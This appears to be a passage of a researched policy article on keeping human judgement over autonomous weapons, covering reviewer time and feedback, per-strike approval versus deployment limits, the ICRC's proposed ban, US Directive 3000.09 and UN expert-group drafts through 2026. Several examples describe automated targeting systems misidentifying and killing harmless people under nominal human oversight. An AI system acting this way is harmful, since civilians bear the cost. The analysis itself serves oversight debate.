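The person who checks a target needs time. If a proper check takes two hours, a staff that wants to attack 1,000 targets on the first day of a war needs 2,000 hours of checking, or 250 eight-hour shifts. With only 25 people working one shift each, it can check 100 targets, and the other 900 must wait or be attacked unchecked. Staff can do some of this work before a war, but then someone has to check again for changes. A commander who sets the number of attacks therefore also decides how much human control there will be.

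The person who approves attacks needs the *authority to refuse*. An attack should stop if she has doubts or does not answer, and refusing should not require more paperwork than approving. Like some bail judges, she may follow recommendations to avoid blame, especially if her superiors investigate only the targets that got away.

A reviewer also needs feedback, because she cannot tell whether she is too trusting or too cautious if she never learns which names were wrong. An army could mix test files of known civilians in with the real ones, with safeguards to keep the test files from reaching any unit, and count how many she rejects. If she approves nine out of ten test files, her review adds almost no protection for civilians.

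These requirements follow from the concern about accuracy. Someone who thinks a person who is targeted is owed individual consideration would add that the reviewer must actually think about that person, which no army can measure directly. In practice, meeting that demand would probably also take time.

### Approving each strike, setting limits, or banning a kind of weapon

Armies can place the human decision at different points. The most obvious option is to have a person approve each strike. This is the only arrangement that lets someone respond to a fact nobody anticipated, such as a signal of surrender the designers had never seen. It also fails most easily, because the enemy can jam the link, a missile can arrive too fast for a person to respond, or a reviewer with a long queue may start approving everything. An early draft of the UN text took the last problem into account. According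 to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), it treated weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation as autonomous.

Setting limits before deployment instead makes the difficult facts less likely to arise. Suppose three harmless men with rifles pass the checkpoint each day, and the turret wrongly shoots 5 per cent of such men. Over 30 days it would kill four or five of them. If the soldiers switch it on for only a single hour, and the men pass at random times, the expected number of deaths is about 0.006, because the turret encounters far fewer harmless men, even though its error rate is the same.

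The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military objectives whatever their current use. Its working paper contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while the troops use it, but may be back on its normal route by the time the weapon detects it. Limiting targets this way doesn't remove every problem, because a tank's crew may be surrendering, and Gisel warns that a weapon designed to strike radars could hit one on a site that civilians also use. Limits on targets therefore need to be combined with limits on place and time.

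The ICRC would also ban weapons that target people. Its proposed wording covers any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC fears that such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering fighters, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. It also fears that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort. In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a ban.

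A ban is simpler to apply than a rule about how much judgement is enough. It would prevent the turret from shooting the shepherd even if nobody had foreseen that case. But it would also exclude a machine that recognized surrender better than soldiers do, or one that could safely wait for the other side to shoot first. How much this matters depends on whether such machines exist, and nobody has yet shown that they do. In August, Reuters reported that no one was known to have used fully autonomous weapons against people (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Straits Times). Heller says that armies have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in several recent wars, but concedes that for two types of drone in Ukraine it is unclear whether that mode was on.

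None of this would have protected the school in Minab, because people approved that attack and aimed at a building. The four requirements apply to decision-support systems as much as to autonomous weapons, but the proposed ban does not cover decision-support systems.

### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and it does not ban weapons that target people. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which Heller quotes, includes systems that an operator can override but that can attack without further input from her. An officer who carefully sets the turret at dawn might satisfy the directive if her superiors considered that level of judgement appropriate.

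The UN expert group spent three years on a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its position in the text changed several times:

- *November 2024.* The draft prohibited states from using systems that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2025 a group of states told the CCW (2025) in a joint paper that they saw growing convergence around the concept.
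- *December 2025.* The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) treated control as a duty. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft did not clearly ban systems without it.
- *July 2026.* The draft report listed specific measures for exercising judgement and control, and required that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It dropped an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's working paper praises the measures and asks for the restriction back.
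- *September 2026.* In den Bosch told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that a weapon "can be understood", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The adopted version also lost the four requirements on predictability and the rest.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair moved the phrase requiring a human evaluation from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. That suggests governments did not agree that existing law already requires one. Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye declared that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use.

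Other governments also disagreed with each other. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later, Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. Human Rights Watch called the result significantly watered down, but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

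| Text | Human judgement | Weapons that target people | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Design must allow "appropriate levels" | Not banned | Binds the US defence department |
| ICRC's proposals (2026) | Specific measures, and only military objectives by nature | Banned | Proposed for a treaty |
| Expert group's draft of December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", and only military objectives by nature | No separate ban | None; a draft |
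| Expert group's report of September 2026 | Control and human judgement, in less detail | No separate ban | Not binding |

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, because all must agree to it. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the *Guardian*, reports that more than 100 states wanted a new law, Russia led the opposition, and the United States was reluctant to commit to a binding treaty. The parties settled on a weaker mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations.

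The experts have until 2028. A News reports that they may also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations.

The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons. It probably would not cover an army that has software choose names and a person approve each one in 20 seconds, unless the experts revive the idea that nominal human input does not count as human control.
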